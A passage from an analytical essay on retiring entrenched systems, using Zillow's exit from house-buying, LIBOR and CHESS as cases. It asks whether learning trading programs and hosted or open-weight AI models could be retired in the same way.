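Zillow's published estimates looked accurate. Half of the estimates for houses on the market were within 2.65% of the sale price, and half of those for other houses were within 7.26%, according to Zillow's annual report for 2021. But buying houses is riskier than publishing estimates, because owners can choose which offers to accept. Suppose several houses are worth $400,000 each, and Zillow offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the rest. The offers are right on average, but owners who know the value accept only the high ones, so Zillow overpays by $20,000 for each house it buys.

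Errors about the whole market are worse because they don't cancel out, and neither do the shared errors of trading agents built on one model. If Zillow owned 10,000 houses worth $4 billion, and its forecasts were typically off by 7% with a correlation of 0.3 between errors, its estimate of their total value would typically be off by about 3.8%, or roughly $150 million.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It stopped making new offers in October, and on 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and write off $304 million because it had paid too much for houses (Zillow, 2021). The write-off came to about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). He also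 cited the pandemic and labour shortages, so the software wasn't the only problem.

Zillow, like Knight Capital, could stop its program much faster than it could get rid of what the program had bought. It could stop making offers at once, but it had already agreed to buy more houses. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on those purchases. It started 2022 with 10,000 houses, ended the year with none and cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 jobs, according to Zillow (2023).

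Few outsiders suffered when Zillow stopped buying homes, because homeowners could still sell through an estate agent or to a rival such as Opendoor, whose offers Zillow began to show in 2023. Zillow kept publishing its price estimates, so it retired only one use of the software. A bank could likewise stop using a model to approve loans but keep using it to advise staff.

### What made retirement possible

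| | LIBOR | CHESS | Zillow's house-buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who depended on it | Parties to contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars | Nearly everyone who trades Australian shares | One company, its staff and some home sellers |
| Substitute | New rates, available from 2018 | None until ASX builds it | Estate agents and rival buyers |
| Who had authority | The FCA, with legislatures for some contracts | ASX, under two regulators | Zillow's management |
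| Time taken | Seven years | About ten years so far, unfinished | About a year |
| Cost | No reliable total | About A$250m written off, A$125m for the new clearing component | $72m for restructuring in 2021, plus $408m in write-downs on houses |

Zillow's write-downs were mostly the cost of bad home purchases, which it would have borne even if it had stayed in the home-buying business. The restructuring figure is a better measure of what it cost to leave.

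In all three cases, somebody had the authority to end the system without asking every user. This was enough for Zillow. ASX could have switched off CHESS on any day, but the real obstacle was that it had no other way to settle trades. LIBOR's users had new rates more than three years before the first panels closed, so they could try the rates in new contracts before moving old contracts to them.

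Replacing LIBOR also required a default for parties who did nothing. With millions of contracts, some parties will miss every letter, and others will refuse to agree because they gain from delay. The American laws and the synthetic rate dealt with both groups. By making LIBOR easier to stop, they strengthened the case for stopping in the earlier calculation. A ban on new contracts should have come sooner, since it would have kept LIBOR from becoming harder to stop.

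Three cases are too few to show that these conditions are always necessary. CHESS and LIBOR differ in many ways, and bad management may explain more of the Australian delay than integration. The new clearing component's successful launch supports this explanation, because brokers depended on clearing just as much during the first attempt.

### Would AI systems meet these conditions?

A trading program that learns its own strategy is easiest to retire when it belongs to one firm. The firm can stop it, sell what it holds and return to an older program, if someone has kept that program working. An AI model shared by many firms raises different problems, depending on whether its developer keeps it on its own computers or publishes the weights.

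| | One firm's learning trader | Learning traders across a market | Model on its developer's computers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody end it? | Yes, the firm | Only through laws in several countries | Yes, the developer | No |
| Is there a substitute? | An older program or staff, if the firm kept them | Programs with fixed rules, if enough remain | Rival models, after testing | Rival models, after testing |
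| Does anyone know all the users? | Yes | Partly, from firms' records | The developer knows its direct customers | No |
| What if users do nothing? | The firm must still sell its holdings | They break the law | The old version could run for a limited time | Their copies keep working |

Retiring trading programs that learn across a whole market would be much harder than retiring LIBOR. LIBOR had one administrator, and Britain had legal power over it. Thousands of firms run their own trading programs, and a supervisor would have to define which programs count as learning. A firm could stop its program from learning during the day, retrain it every night and claim that the program followed fixed rules.

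Freezing the programs might work as a temporary measure, much as the synthetic LIBOR rate did. Each firm would keep trading with its latest strategy but stop training it while building a replacement. The frozen strategies would probably become outdated sooner than the synthetic rate, which still followed current interest rates every day, because they couldn't adapt to changes in the economy or in rivals' behavior.

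Developers already retire hosted models, usually with some months' notice to business customers, but not always smoothly. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many users complained. As with TikTok's shutdown, the obstacle was users' reaction, since the removal was technically easy.

Banks could replace LIBOR with SOFR plus a fixed adjustment, but no fixed adjustment turns one AI model's answers into another's, so a bank that changes models has to test every important use again. That is a reason to test exit plans before a developer sets a date for retiring a model. The developer could help by running the old version for existing customers only, until a fixed end date. The FCA arranged something similar with synthetic LIBOR, but it had the legal power to compel LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing.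 A British regulator would probably find it much harder to make an American developer keep an old model running for a few banks.
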